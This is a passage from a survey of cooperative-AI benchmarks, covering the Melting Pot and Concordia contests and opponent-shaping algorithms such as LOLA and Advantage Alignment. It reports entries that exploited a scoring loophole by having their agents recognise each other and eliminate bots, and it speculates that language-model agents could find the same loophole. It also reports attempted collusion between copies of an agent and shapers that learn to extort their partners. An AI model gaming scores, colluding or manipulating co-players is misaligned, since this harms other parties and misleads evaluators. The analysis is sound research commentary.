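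The scale also depends on the reference agents at its ends. Agapiou and colleagues usually set the lower end with an agent that acts at random and the upper end with "exploiters", agents that train directly on the test scenario for their own reward. In Coins, another of the games, random play scores so badly that every trained agent looks good by comparison, although none learned to cooperate. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than random play. Leibo and colleagues had already seen exploiters fail in Clean Up and attributed this to their selfishness, since the game needs somebody to clean. When an exploiter fails, the top of the scale is too low, and the other agents' scores look better than they should.

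The reference results also suggest that a score can depend heavily on things other than social skill. Agapiou and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. A general-purpose one called ACB came first, and OPRE, the only one designed for several agents, came last. An earlier version of ACB had come last in the 2021 paper. They attribute its rise mainly to a component added since then, which rescales rewards of very different sizes and has nothing to do with cooperation.

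Agents that shared their rewards during training did worse on average than selfish ones, partly because an agent has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped when everyone receives the same reward. But in Clean Up, only agents trained with shared rewards did significantly better than random play. Doing well across the whole suite therefore seems to require agents that can tell when to be selfish, and none of the reference agents could.

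### The contest

Researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and elsewhere ran a contest on Melting Pot at NeurIPS 2023, funded partly by a grant from the foundation. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 in computing for groups that lacked it or were underrepresented. Teams had to enter a population for each of four substrates.

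- Clean Up has seven players.
- Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena has eight. Players collect green tokens, which stand for cooperating, or red ones, which stand for defecting. When one player challenges another, each is paid according to the mixture of tokens it holds.
- Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of the field has that colour, so the group gains by agreeing on one. Half the players prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green.
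- Territory: Rooms has nine. Players earn points by painting walls in their own colour, and can break into each other's rooms and eliminate the occupants.

The teams' agents went through three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 of the held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
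| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams could study the public scenarios and the bots in them. They did not get the code or any details of the bots in the 51 held-out scenarios, but for ten days they received scores on 12 of these and could revise their agents in response, so the final test was not entirely new. Ranking teams on only the other 39 would have better tested how agents perform with unfamiliar bots. In the final phase, each team chose up to three of its existing submissions, and the best one determined its rank.

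The Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams, while Trivedi and colleagues report over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. The team counts are consistent, but 600 people in 117 teams would mean more than five per team, which seems high for a contest open to independent researchers. Trivedi and colleagues most likely counted submissions and called them participants. Neither account matches the 73 teams of the development phase, perhaps because some teams signed up without submitting a working entry. Twenty-three teams completed the contest.

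### How the best entries won

The team in first place, Marlshmallows, entered no trained agents. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game.

In Clean Up, its agents first walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others eat apples for the rest of the game. A cleaner switches to eating if it sees no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the water. It goes back to cleaning when it has seen no apples for three steps. Any agent that did not reach the wall in time also becomes a cleaner.

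The line lets agents from the same team recognise each other, and Marlshmallows used a similar trick in Territory: Rooms. Each of its agents starts with a fixed sequence of turns and paint shots, and treats any neighbour that does not perform the sequence as a bot. The agents then try to shoot the bots they can reach while staying out of the bots' range. Marlshmallows won the cooperation contest, but its agents prefer to defect in the prisoner's dilemma game, where they pick up red tokens if they can see any.

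Another leading team, monkey_king, also relied on rules. Its agents line up at the river in Clean Up, count their teammates at step 30, and assign roles based on the number. With two teammates, for example, one eats and the other cleans when necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma game, its agents are more trusting than those of Marlshmallows. They seek cooperation at first and defect only after others have repeatedly defected on them.

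The best teams that did use reinforcement learning put a good deal of human knowledge into the rewards. MeltingTeam gave its agents extra points in Clean Up for each polluted tile they cleaned, and chose red in advance as the berry colour to plant in Allelopathic Harvest. Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for planting red and for killing anyone who planted another colour. Such rewards solve much of the social problem for the agents, since the difficulty in Allelopathic Harvest is getting sixteen players with different tastes to settle on a colour.

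These teams also looked for ways for their agents to recognise each other. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team rookie wanted its agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could spot each other, but it had mixed up the codes for red and blue and found out only on the last day. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma game was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. It could not see how its agents would learn to tell the two apart from images alone, so it trained them simply to cooperate.

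### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues examined videos and the bots' returns, and found that teams with high scores often left the bots with little. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. This problem was worse in rule-based entries than in learned ones. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and they admit they had not considered hand-written agents.

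The organisers also found that the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. Of the eight teams whose abilities they estimated, the winner was the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma game, although it was strong in scenarios that called for fitting in with a majority of bots, defending itself or being flexible. With hindsight, the organisers would have ranked teams on each substrate separately and used several measures of social welfare. They suspect that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

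They were more positive about learning, and describe the success of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) as significant progress on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Several of the eight teams that beat the best baseline did use it, which partly supports their view. But Agapiou and colleagues had presented their reference agents as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods achieve, and warned that they had not tuned each one carefully. A team that spends weeks adjusting rewards for four known games can beat such agents without having found a better way to teach cooperation.

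### What a win by hand-written rules shows

Marlshmallows did not cheat. Agapiou and colleagues write that "anything goes" in preparing agents, as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios, and the contest followed the same principle. The team's rules also got agents to divide the work after the game began, as Melting Pot's designers had hoped agents would learn to do. This is necessary because a team cannot assign roles in advance, and a line at the wall is a simple and effective method.

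The hand-written rules also did well with bots whose details their author had not seen. In a sense they generalised, but they did so through a person's understanding of the game. The organisers note that the rules of all four games are fairly intuitive, so a programmer could watch an episode, see what went wrong and correct it. They think more complicated games might have favoured trained agents. That is plausible, but it would also make these four games a poor choice for finding out what only learning can achieve.

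Hand-written rules topped the leaderboard, a useful result because it shows that the trained agents were far from the best possible play. But researchers cannot tell from the leaderboard how much of a trained agent's score comes from social skill, as opposed to good reward design or a component that rescales rewards. The contest score is therefore a weak measure of learned cooperation and a better measure of how well a group of teammates does among strangers.

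The scoring formula was a separate weakness, which the organisers could have foreseen. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the score measured only whether focal agents achieved theirs. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues had proposed that researchers also look at what happens to the bots, as an indication of what agents might do to people, and had published such figures for their own agents. The organisers knew about this measure and could have included it in the ranking, but they calculated it only afterwards.

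Their assumption about trained agents was more reasonable. An agent that learns only from images and points has no easy way to find out which players are on its side, and MeltingTeam's experience supports this. But a language-model agent, if it can read the rules and work out how the score is calculated, might find the same loophole the programmer did. The flaw therefore probably matters more for this newer kind of agent than for the kind the suite was built to test.

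A team's average score was also a poor guide to how it would do in a new scenario. Trivedi and colleagues labelled each scenario by its substrate, its mode, and whether it required defence or flexibility, then used the labels to predict the scores of eight entries in scenarios they had set aside. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from a team's average score were off by about 0.2, while the best model using the labels was off by about 0.1 (these are the square roots of the paper's mean squared errors). They set aside few scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, continues this kind of analysis by applying ability profiles to populations of agents from the contest. The contest is therefore useful whatever the quality of the winning entries, because people who evaluate AI systems can learn from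 how a test failed.

### What researchers still use

The games are the part of Melting Pot that has lasted best. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes agents trained on six of them, including Clean Up and Stag Hunt. Guo and colleagues took most of the nine environments in SocialJax from *Melting Pot 2.0*. On the same machine, training for a billion steps in Coins took under 3 hours with SocialJax and about 150 or 1,300 hours with Melting Pot, depending on the training software. Much of Melting Pot's computing goes into images, but the contest's organisers had found that agents did about as well when each 64-pixel tile was reduced to a single pixel.

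With the faster version, Guo and colleagues could test how much of their rewards agents have to share before they cooperate. In Clean Up, agents that kept all their rewards earned nothing, because hardly anyone cleaned. When each agent valued another's point half as much as its own, the average return was about 1,780. With seven players, that means keeping a quarter of each reward and giving an eighth to each of the others. When agents shared everything equally, the return fell to about 970, possibly because an agent could no longer tell which of its actions had earned rewards, or could benefit from the others' work without contributing. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a game in which apples do not grow back once a patch is bare, sharing everything equally worked best.

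These results describe how reinforcement learners respond to rewards, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same proportions from a language model that has already learned what free-riding is. They do show that the games can still produce new findings for reinforcement learning researchers.

Researchers have kept the test with unfamiliar bots less consistently, even when they use the games. Guo and colleagues compare training methods by the agents' returns and by measures of behaviour such as the number of river tiles cleaned, without a background population. *CoDreamer* (2024), which is about agents that communicate while learning to predict their environment, uses four Melting Pot games but leaves out the test scenarios. It also replaces the players' separate rewards with their sum, so no player has a reason to be selfish. These choices are reasonable in both papers, but a researcher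 who makes them is using Melting Pot as one of many available collections of games.

An exception is *Molten Pot*, the benchmark that won Claude Formanek the poster prize. It uses five Melting Pot substrates, 47 social scenarios and about a terabyte of recorded play. ICML lists it on its 2026 site. The benchmark keeps Melting Pot's central question, whether agents can cope with partners whose identity and motives they have to infer, and makes it harder. Learning from recorded data is also closer to how language models learn in pretraining, though these recordings are of grid-world moves, not text.

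Google DeepMind's original *Melting Pot* software seems to have stopped growing. Its front page on GitHub presents the 2023 contest as the latest news. The page still promises to extend the suite in the coming years, but lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios, about the same as in the 2022 edition. An old announcement is weak evidence of neglect, since finished software can still work. A more practical difficulty is that the code for the reference agents is not public, according to Guo and colleagues, so other researchers have the published scores but cannot easily retrain the agents to compare them with new ones.

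Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into the Melting Pot game Commons Harvest. The game shows its players an image, so the researchers wrote software that translates the state of the game into a form the language models can use. They also gave the agents short-term and long-term memory and separate modules for different kinds of thinking. Their preliminary finding was that the agents were inclined to cooperate but had trouble doing it effectively. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would behave. The translation software may also have affected the result, because an agent that plays badly through it may be a poor cooperator or may just have trouble navigating a grid.

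The study shows that a language model can play in a Melting Pot substrate if someone translates between the game and the model. The background populations are much harder to reuse. They distinguish Melting Pot from an ordinary set of games, and they took the designers a lot of work, since a bot had to be specified, trained and checked before a scenario could exist. Each bot is a network that reads the pixels of one game and responds with moves such as turning, cleaning or firing, so it cannot even be used in another substrate. A language-model agent among the bots in Clean Up could clean, eat and shoot, but it could not ask another player to take a turn at the river or promise to take the next one. For their next contest, the organisers therefore turned to language-model agents and a different simulation framework, Concordia, where they needed new co-players.

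## The Concordia contest: the same test design with language models

Concordia is free software from Google DeepMind for simulating groups of people with language models. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* in December 2023, the month of the NeurIPS conference that hosted the Melting Pot contest. Five of the ten authors had also written the first Melting Pot paper. The team wanted to use language models for problems that researchers had until then studied with payoff tables or MARL, including social dilemmas and the management of shared resources.

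### How a Concordia game works

The design copies tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players announce what their characters try to do and one person, the game master, tells them what happens. In Concordia, language models play both parts. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. Each agent has a long-term memory, which is a list of sentences about what it has seen and done. Small modules called components read the memory, and each writes a short statement about one subject, such as the agent's character, its plan or its finances.
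2. The software joins these statements into one text and asks a language model what this person would do next. The answer is ordinary English, such as "Alex makes breakfast".
3. The game master reads the attempted action and writes a sentence recording what happened. It also keeps track of any quantities the experimenter cares about, such as money or votes, and can stop a player from spending more than it has.
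4. The game master tells each player what that player could have noticed, and the sentences go into the players' memories.

Vezhnevets and colleagues took the memory system from *Generative Agents*, the simulated town of April 2023, and made the rest easier to rearrange.

Unlike the agents in Clean Up, a Concordia agent has no score to increase unless someone adds one. Its language model continues a text about a certain kind of person in a certain situation, and Concordia's developers stress that there is "no utility function under the hood". A dilemma therefore tempts the agent only to the extent that the text makes private gain matter to the character. The same model can act selfishly when the prompt describes an economist and generously when it describes a good neighbour.

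### A bargain over apples

In Haggling, one of the contest's settings, two to four fruit merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds. Both sides gain if they agree, but each wants a price that favors it.

In one game, a contest entry played a seller called Maeve Parsnipvale. Maeve admitted to a buyer, Linnea, that her apples were bruised, and suggested they would make a good pie. She said she had paid two coins apiece and would accept one and a half. When Linnea offered one coin, Maeve proposed one and a quarter.

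The score depends on the deal. In an invented example, an apple is worth one coin to the seller and three to the buyer. At a price of two coins, each gains one. At two and a half, the seller gains one and a half and the buyer gains half a coin. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

The contest's organisers had a language model summarise the game, and the summary praised Maeve's patience and reported "a pragmatic agreement". But if she really paid two coins, she would lose money at both prices she named. She may have been bluffing, or the model that wrote her lines may have got the arithmetic wrong, and the conversation sounds equally cooperative in either case.

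### The 2024 contest

The organisers presented the new contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, as a successor to the one on Melting Pot. Their conference abstract, *The Concordia Contest*, opens with the success of the earlier event. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* lists building a community of researchers who work on cooperation between language models as the main aim, and finding out which agent designs cooperate best as a secondary one.

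Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings.

| Setting | What the players do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then choose in a prisoner's dilemma, a game of Chicken or a Stag Hunt | Private gain against the group's |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends, though some pubs close unexpectedly | A favourite pub against company |
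| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | A better price against losing the deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher pay | A day's wage against a strike that needs enough strikers |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Demands at home against a common defence |

Teams wrote the code and prompts around a language model, which the organisers call scaffolding, but did not train the model itself. The organisers ran every entry on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. In the paper's notation, an agent that receives an observation o acts according to LLM(f(o)), and a team submitted only f. A team could give its agent a better memory, make it do sums, or have it consider the other players' motives before speaking. The organisers also limited the number of calls to the model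 at each step, so that a team could not win by using more computation.

The test followed Melting Pot, including its resident and visitor modes. The background players followed strategies modelled on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only if others do. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked them on 14 held-out scenarios with different places, times, co-players and numbers of players. The best entries then played each other.

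Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. Their general protocol scores an agent by the share of players who act cooperatively together. In their account of the contest, a model gave each agent a number based on what happened to it, and the ranking used these individual returns. The two methods may agree in practice, because the organisers tried to choose settings where an agent does well only by finding gains for both sides. But if a strike succeeds while one worker stays at work and collects wages, that worker's score could differ between the two methods.

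### What the entries achieved

The foundation counts 197 participants, 878 attempts to submit an agent, and 25 teams in the final evaluation. It reports that 15 of the 25 entries beat the best baseline. Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better than theirs, a preset "rational agent". Both figures probably come from the same results, because 15 entries rank above the rational agent in the paper's main table, but most lead by so little that the difference could be due to chance.

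The main ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. The top entry had 1588 points and the rational agent 1477, a gap of 111 points. On the usual scale, this means that the stronger agent comes out ahead about 65 per cent of the time. The baseline was also not fixed in advance. According to release notes from Google DeepMind (2026), the version of Concordia used for the final evaluation came out on 25 November 2024, six days after the final entries were due, and included improved baseline agents.

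The five best entries and the rational agent then played each other, with quite different results.

| Agent | Elo among all entries | Elo among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| In2AI Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |

The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looks for common ground among the other players while taking its own expected profit into account. Megamind, which picks one of several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, fell from first place to last. Three alternative ranking methods put Megamind fourth and the baseline last, but the top three are the same in all of them. An agent's rank therefore depended a good deal on who else was playing, which is a reason to test agents with more than one set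 of unfamiliar players.

Averaged over all agents and held-out scenarios, the score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. This scale avoids a weakness of Melting Pot's, which depended on how well a set of reference agents played. But an average of 0.426 does not necessarily mean that the agents missed more than half of what they could have achieved together. In the invented apple trade, the seller's best possible result is to take the whole gain of two coins. If that counted as 1 and no deal as 0, an even split would score 0.5, even though the two traders had achieved the whole gain.

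Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents generalise well to different settings and partners. Several teams reported much higher scores during development than in the final test, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these teams may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios. However, every entry ran on the same 9-billion-parameter model, whose output sometimes had nothing to do with the game, so the results don't show whether the agents' failures reflect the limits of language models in general or of this one. Teams also complained that agents said one thing and did another, and that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. The results are decent evidence about scaffolding for a small 2024 model, but poor evidence about how well current models cooperate.

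### Which abilities were weakest

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled with persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Each agent's abilities were also estimated with the method that Tešić and colleagues applied to the Melting Pot entries. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

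These findings call for some caution because there were only five settings. All of them except Haggling have the persuasion label, so an agent is "weak at persuasion" if it does worse in those four. Only Pub Coordination is labelled for coordination, and only Reality Show for following conventions. An agent may do badly in the pub setting because it coordinates poorly, or because it loses track of which pubs have closed. Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the test measures cooperation, but they would see the same pattern if those settings were harder for some other reason. Several settings for each ability would make the two explanations easier to tell apart.

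### The two contests compared

| Feature | Melting Pot contest, 2023 | Concordia contest, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Four grid worlds | Five settings in text |
| Entry | A population for each game | One agent for all settings |
| What teams made | Trained networks or hand-written rules | Code and prompts for a shared model |
| Co-players | Networks trained by the designers, steered by rules | Designers' agents, then rival entries |
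| Resident and visitor modes | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out scenarios | 51 | 14 |
| Whose results counted | The focal agents' | The focal agent's |
| Ends of the scale | Best and worst reference agents | Highest and lowest possible scores |
| Teams in the final test | 23 | 25 |
| Prizes | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The Concordia contest kept almost all of the Melting Pot contest's organisation. Twelve of the 18 people who wrote the Concordia results paper had also written the report on the Melting Pot contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the 2024 event, *Cooperative AI Contest*, again offered $50,000 in computing credits for researchers with few resources and used the same definition of cooperative intelligence. Entrants eventually received $33,000 in computing support, but 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey said that limited computing had held them back.

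The contest needed new environments and background players. Methods for training reinforcement learners did not apply, because Google had finished training Gemma before the teams started. Teams could still use knowledge of how groups cooperate, and one drew on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on managing common resources.

The organisers also tried to avoid the problem that had embarrassed them in 2023, when teams won by leaving the bots with little. They chose settings that were meant to reward mutual gain, and they allowed only one agent for all of them, which made it harder to write rules for a particular game. Some teams still looked for loopholes. Secret AIgent tried to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them, as the Marlshmallows agents had done by lining up at the wall. In conversation, though, agents cannot identify each other by where they stand, and a stranger can imitate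 a phrase. Another entry, Sherlock, looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy when it found them. The two entries finished 20th and 23rd of the 26 agents in the main ranking.

### Problems that come with language

The authors of Concordia knew in 2023 that language models would cause problems that grid worlds do not have.

Language models often respond differently when the same question is reworded, so Vezhnevets and colleagues recommended varying the details that should not matter and checking that they don't. The contest varied names, places and times, which helps, but the results paper does not report a test of the same dilemma in different words. Without one, a low score in a new scenario may mean that the agent cooperates badly with new people, or that something in the wording of the new description lowered its score. In Melting Pot, researchers could keep the game the same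 down to the pixel and change only the bots.

Language models have also been trained on text about the famous games. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that it is not valid simply to ask a model to play the prisoner's dilemma, since it has "read" countless papers about it. Reality Show disguises three textbook games as episodes of a television programme, keeping the players' incentives the same. Several teams wrote prompts that could help a model recognise the game despite such a disguise, which many researchers think solves the problem. Secret AIgent's prompt included game theory, and the prompt for fluffyagent_v16, which came second, requested advice grounded in it. This was allowed, and an agent that recognises a dilemma may well act better for it, but the score doesn't show whether the agent worked out how to cooperate or reproduced what a textbook recommends. A new reinforcement learner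 in Gathering could not have had this advantage, although a person writing its rules could.

A third difficulty is that the game master is also a language model. In Clean Up, an apple is worth one point whoever eats it, but in Concordia a model may have to judge whether a vague promise counts as an agreement, and it can make mistakes or favour one way of speaking. Google DeepMind's release notes for later versions show how such errors happen. A version from February 2026 fixed a fault in which the software treated identical actions in different rounds as duplicates, so the game master could work from out-of-date information. This fault could matter for steady cooperation in a repeated game, where players take the same action each round. In March 2026 the developers let users switch off observations written by a model, to stop information leaking to players. It is unclear from the notes whether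 these faults affected the 2024 contest.

Careful design can reduce the third problem more easily than the other two. Researchers can write the rules and payoffs as ordinary code and leave only the conversation to a model. The contest already did this to some extent, with a component that calculated payoffs from how many players cooperated. That component still needed a repair on 13 November 2024, near the end of the development phase, because some players could not see the results of certain steps.

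### Concordia after the contest

Google DeepMind released version 2.0 in July 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* (2025) announced it in August. The game master, like the players, now consists of interchangeable components. Researchers can choose whether players take turns or act at the same time, and can save a simulation and resume it later.

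*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for people who test AI systems, people who want a good story, and people who want to model society. The researchers use the contest as their example of testing, which they say requires standard scenarios, clear measures of success, controlled changes and play with different partners. The new design also lets researchers look for the cause of a failure. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, they can replace its planning component, leave everything else unchanged and run the same scenario again. This is harder to do cleanly with a trained network, which has no separate planning part to replace.

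Later users have mostly used Concordia to model society. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares it with MARL for simulating how people respond to different systems of government. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses it to study whether models can reason about what others think, and has agents choose from a list of actions, which leaves the game master less to interpret. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) offers a version for people who do not write code. None of these projects is a contest with held-out strangers. Researchers have also kept Melting Pot's games more often than its test.

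### Did the second contest need the first?

Testing an agent with strangers is a much older idea than Melting Pot. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and tit-for-tat won. In 2010 the computer scientist Peter Stone and colleagues coined the term "ad hoc teamwork" for cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Smith and colleagues list Stone among the notable participants in the Concordia contest.

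Axelrod's tournaments and research on ad hoc teamwork each contain only part of the design. Axelrod's players had conflicting interests but only two possible moves and no way to talk, and research on ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that the teammates want the same thing. Melting Pot combined strangers with mixed motives in many different games, and tested agents both as the majority and as the minority. But Smith and colleagues justify resident and visitor modes with evolutionary game theory, which researchers have used since the 1970s to study whether a population can resist a few newcomers with a different strategy. A researcher who knew these three literatures could have designed the test without a grid world.

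Someone would still have had to apply this test design to language models. In 2023 several groups built environments for language-model agents to interact in, so such environments did not depend on the Melting Pot team. But Smith and colleagues say that existing tests typically used fixed partners or pure competition. They have an interest in saying so, since their own contest fills that gap. If they are right, the Melting Pot team brought this kind of test to language models before others did.

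The first contest's most likely benefit was that it made the second quicker to organise. Its organisers opened the second about nine months after Concordia's release, with a protocol, a funder and a team that had already learned from one badly designed score. They did not need Melting Pot's full collection of games and bots for this, because the 2021 paper and one contest would have given them the protocol and most of the experience. The trained bots were no use in Fruitville.

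## Training agents to take account of each other's learning

Teams in the Concordia contest could not train the language model, so they could not use the training algorithms that other researchers had developed to get self-interested agents to cooperate. An important family of these algorithms uses opponent shaping, in which an agent deliberately steers what another agent learns. Researchers first tried it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a tiny grid world. Since late 2025 they have also used it to fine-tune language models (train finished models further), which makes it one of the clearest cases of a method transferring from simple testbeds to language models.

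### Why two selfish learners stop cooperating

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, each player in effect starts with 1 point, and cooperating takes 1 point from that player and gives the other player 3. Defecting therefore always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating. A policy-gradient learner, the usual kind in language-model training, adjusts its policy to raise its expected reward, so it learns to defect.

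Memory makes cooperation possible. Suppose the game repeats, and player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 has cooperated and with probability b after player 2 has defected. To keep the example simple, player 2 has no memory and cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, the players earn on average

V₁ = 1 + 3q − [qa + (1 − q)b]

V₂ = 1 + 3[qa + (1 − q)b] − q

The expression in square brackets is the share of rounds in which player 1 cooperates. As player 2 cooperates more often, V₂ changes at the rate 3(a − b) − 1, so player 2 gains from cooperating more only if a − b is greater than 1/3. For tit-for-tat, a − b is 1, which gives player 2 a good reason to cooperate.

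However, V₁ changes at the rate −q as a rises, and at −(1 − q) as b rises. Neither rate is ever positive, so an ordinary learner never raises a or b. As long as player 2 sometimes cooperates, a keeps falling. Once a is below a third, the gap must also be below a third, and player 2 learns to defect. Player 1 then meets only defection and lowers b to zero. Both players end up defecting, wherever they started.

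Player 1 would gain a great deal if player 2 cooperated, and could get player 2 to cooperate by widening the gap. But player 1's learning rule treats q as fixed, so it does not account for this effect.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested pairs of learners in which both had memory. In their version of the game, each player received −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs, so nearly all of them ended up defecting.

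### Looking one step ahead

Their alternative, known as LOLA, has an agent work out how its partner is about to learn and choose its own change of policy accordingly. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy parameters, agent 1 makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term after θ₁ is the ordinary learner's step, with step size δ. The last term is the correction. Its first bracketed factor is how much agent 1 gains if agent 2's policy changes, and its second is how much agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns. Agent 2's learning step has size η.

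In the example above, suppose a, b and q start at 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.1. The ordinary step lowers a and b by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 each. Player 1's payoff rises at the rate 3 − (a − b) = 3 as q increases. Raising a increases player 2's incentive to cooperate at the rate 3, and raising b reduces it at the same rate. LOLA therefore adds a correction of 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.09 to a and subtracts the same amount from b.

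| | a | b | Gap | Player 2's incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| One ordinary step | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −1.00 |
| One LOLA step | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.46 |
| Two LOLA steps | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.37 | +0.11 |

Player 2 keeps learning in the ordinary way, and its q has dropped to 0.4 by the second step. After that step, player 2 gets a higher payoff by cooperating than by defecting. Player 1 has moved towards tit-for-tat only to increase its own payoff.

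The example also shows that LOLA depends on memory. An agent that cannot react to its partner's last move always has a equal to b. With these payoffs, that makes the correction zero, so LOLA does the same as an ordinary learner.

In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, and 81 per cent of the agents behaved consistently with tit-for-tat, compared with 21 per cent of ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner scored −1.28, while its partner scored −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, who scored −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more than its partner.

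"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also reports results from the Coin Game, a small grid world in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of both colours. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, or about 60 per cent if the agents had to estimate their partner's parameters from its behaviour.

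LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, and it looks only one learning step ahead. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

A group at Oxford, whose new lab the Cooperative AI Foundation was then supporting, found a way around most of these problems. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the partner's whole course of learning as a game to win:

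1. The shaper picks a policy for one episode of the prisoner's dilemma or another game.
2. The two agents play the episode, and the shaper receives its total score as a reward.
3. The partner learns from the episode by whatever method it uses.
4. The shaper observes the outcome and picks its next policy. In the simple games this happens 100 times in a row.

A standard trial-and-error method then trains the shaper to maximise its total reward over the whole sequence. The shaper needs no information about how the partner learns, and it can take a loss now for a gain fifty episodes later.

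When Lu and colleagues trained a shaper against ordinary learners, it learned extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. In the example above, an extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects earns 1 point a round and one that always cooperates earns 1.8, so the partner earns the most by always cooperating. The extortioner then earns 3.4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

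Two shapers learned to cooperate with each other when Lu and colleagues first trained each against ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with another shaper. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes the outcome as depending on the partner, with shapers commonly exploiting ordinary learners but reciprocating with each other.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), whose first author, Akbir Khan, is also named in the foundation's opponent-shaping grant, simplified the approach for larger games. It defines shaping as acting "to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics", which fits both outcomes.

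### Advantage Alignment

The method that was applied to language models comes from a group in Montreal. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) built on *LOQA* (2024) in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. *LOQA* shapes a partner's behaviour by changing how much reward the partner expects from each of its actions. They assume that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses actions more often when it expects more reward from them.

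An advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent could have expected in that situation. Policy-gradient learners already use advantages. If the advantage is positive the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative the action becomes less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

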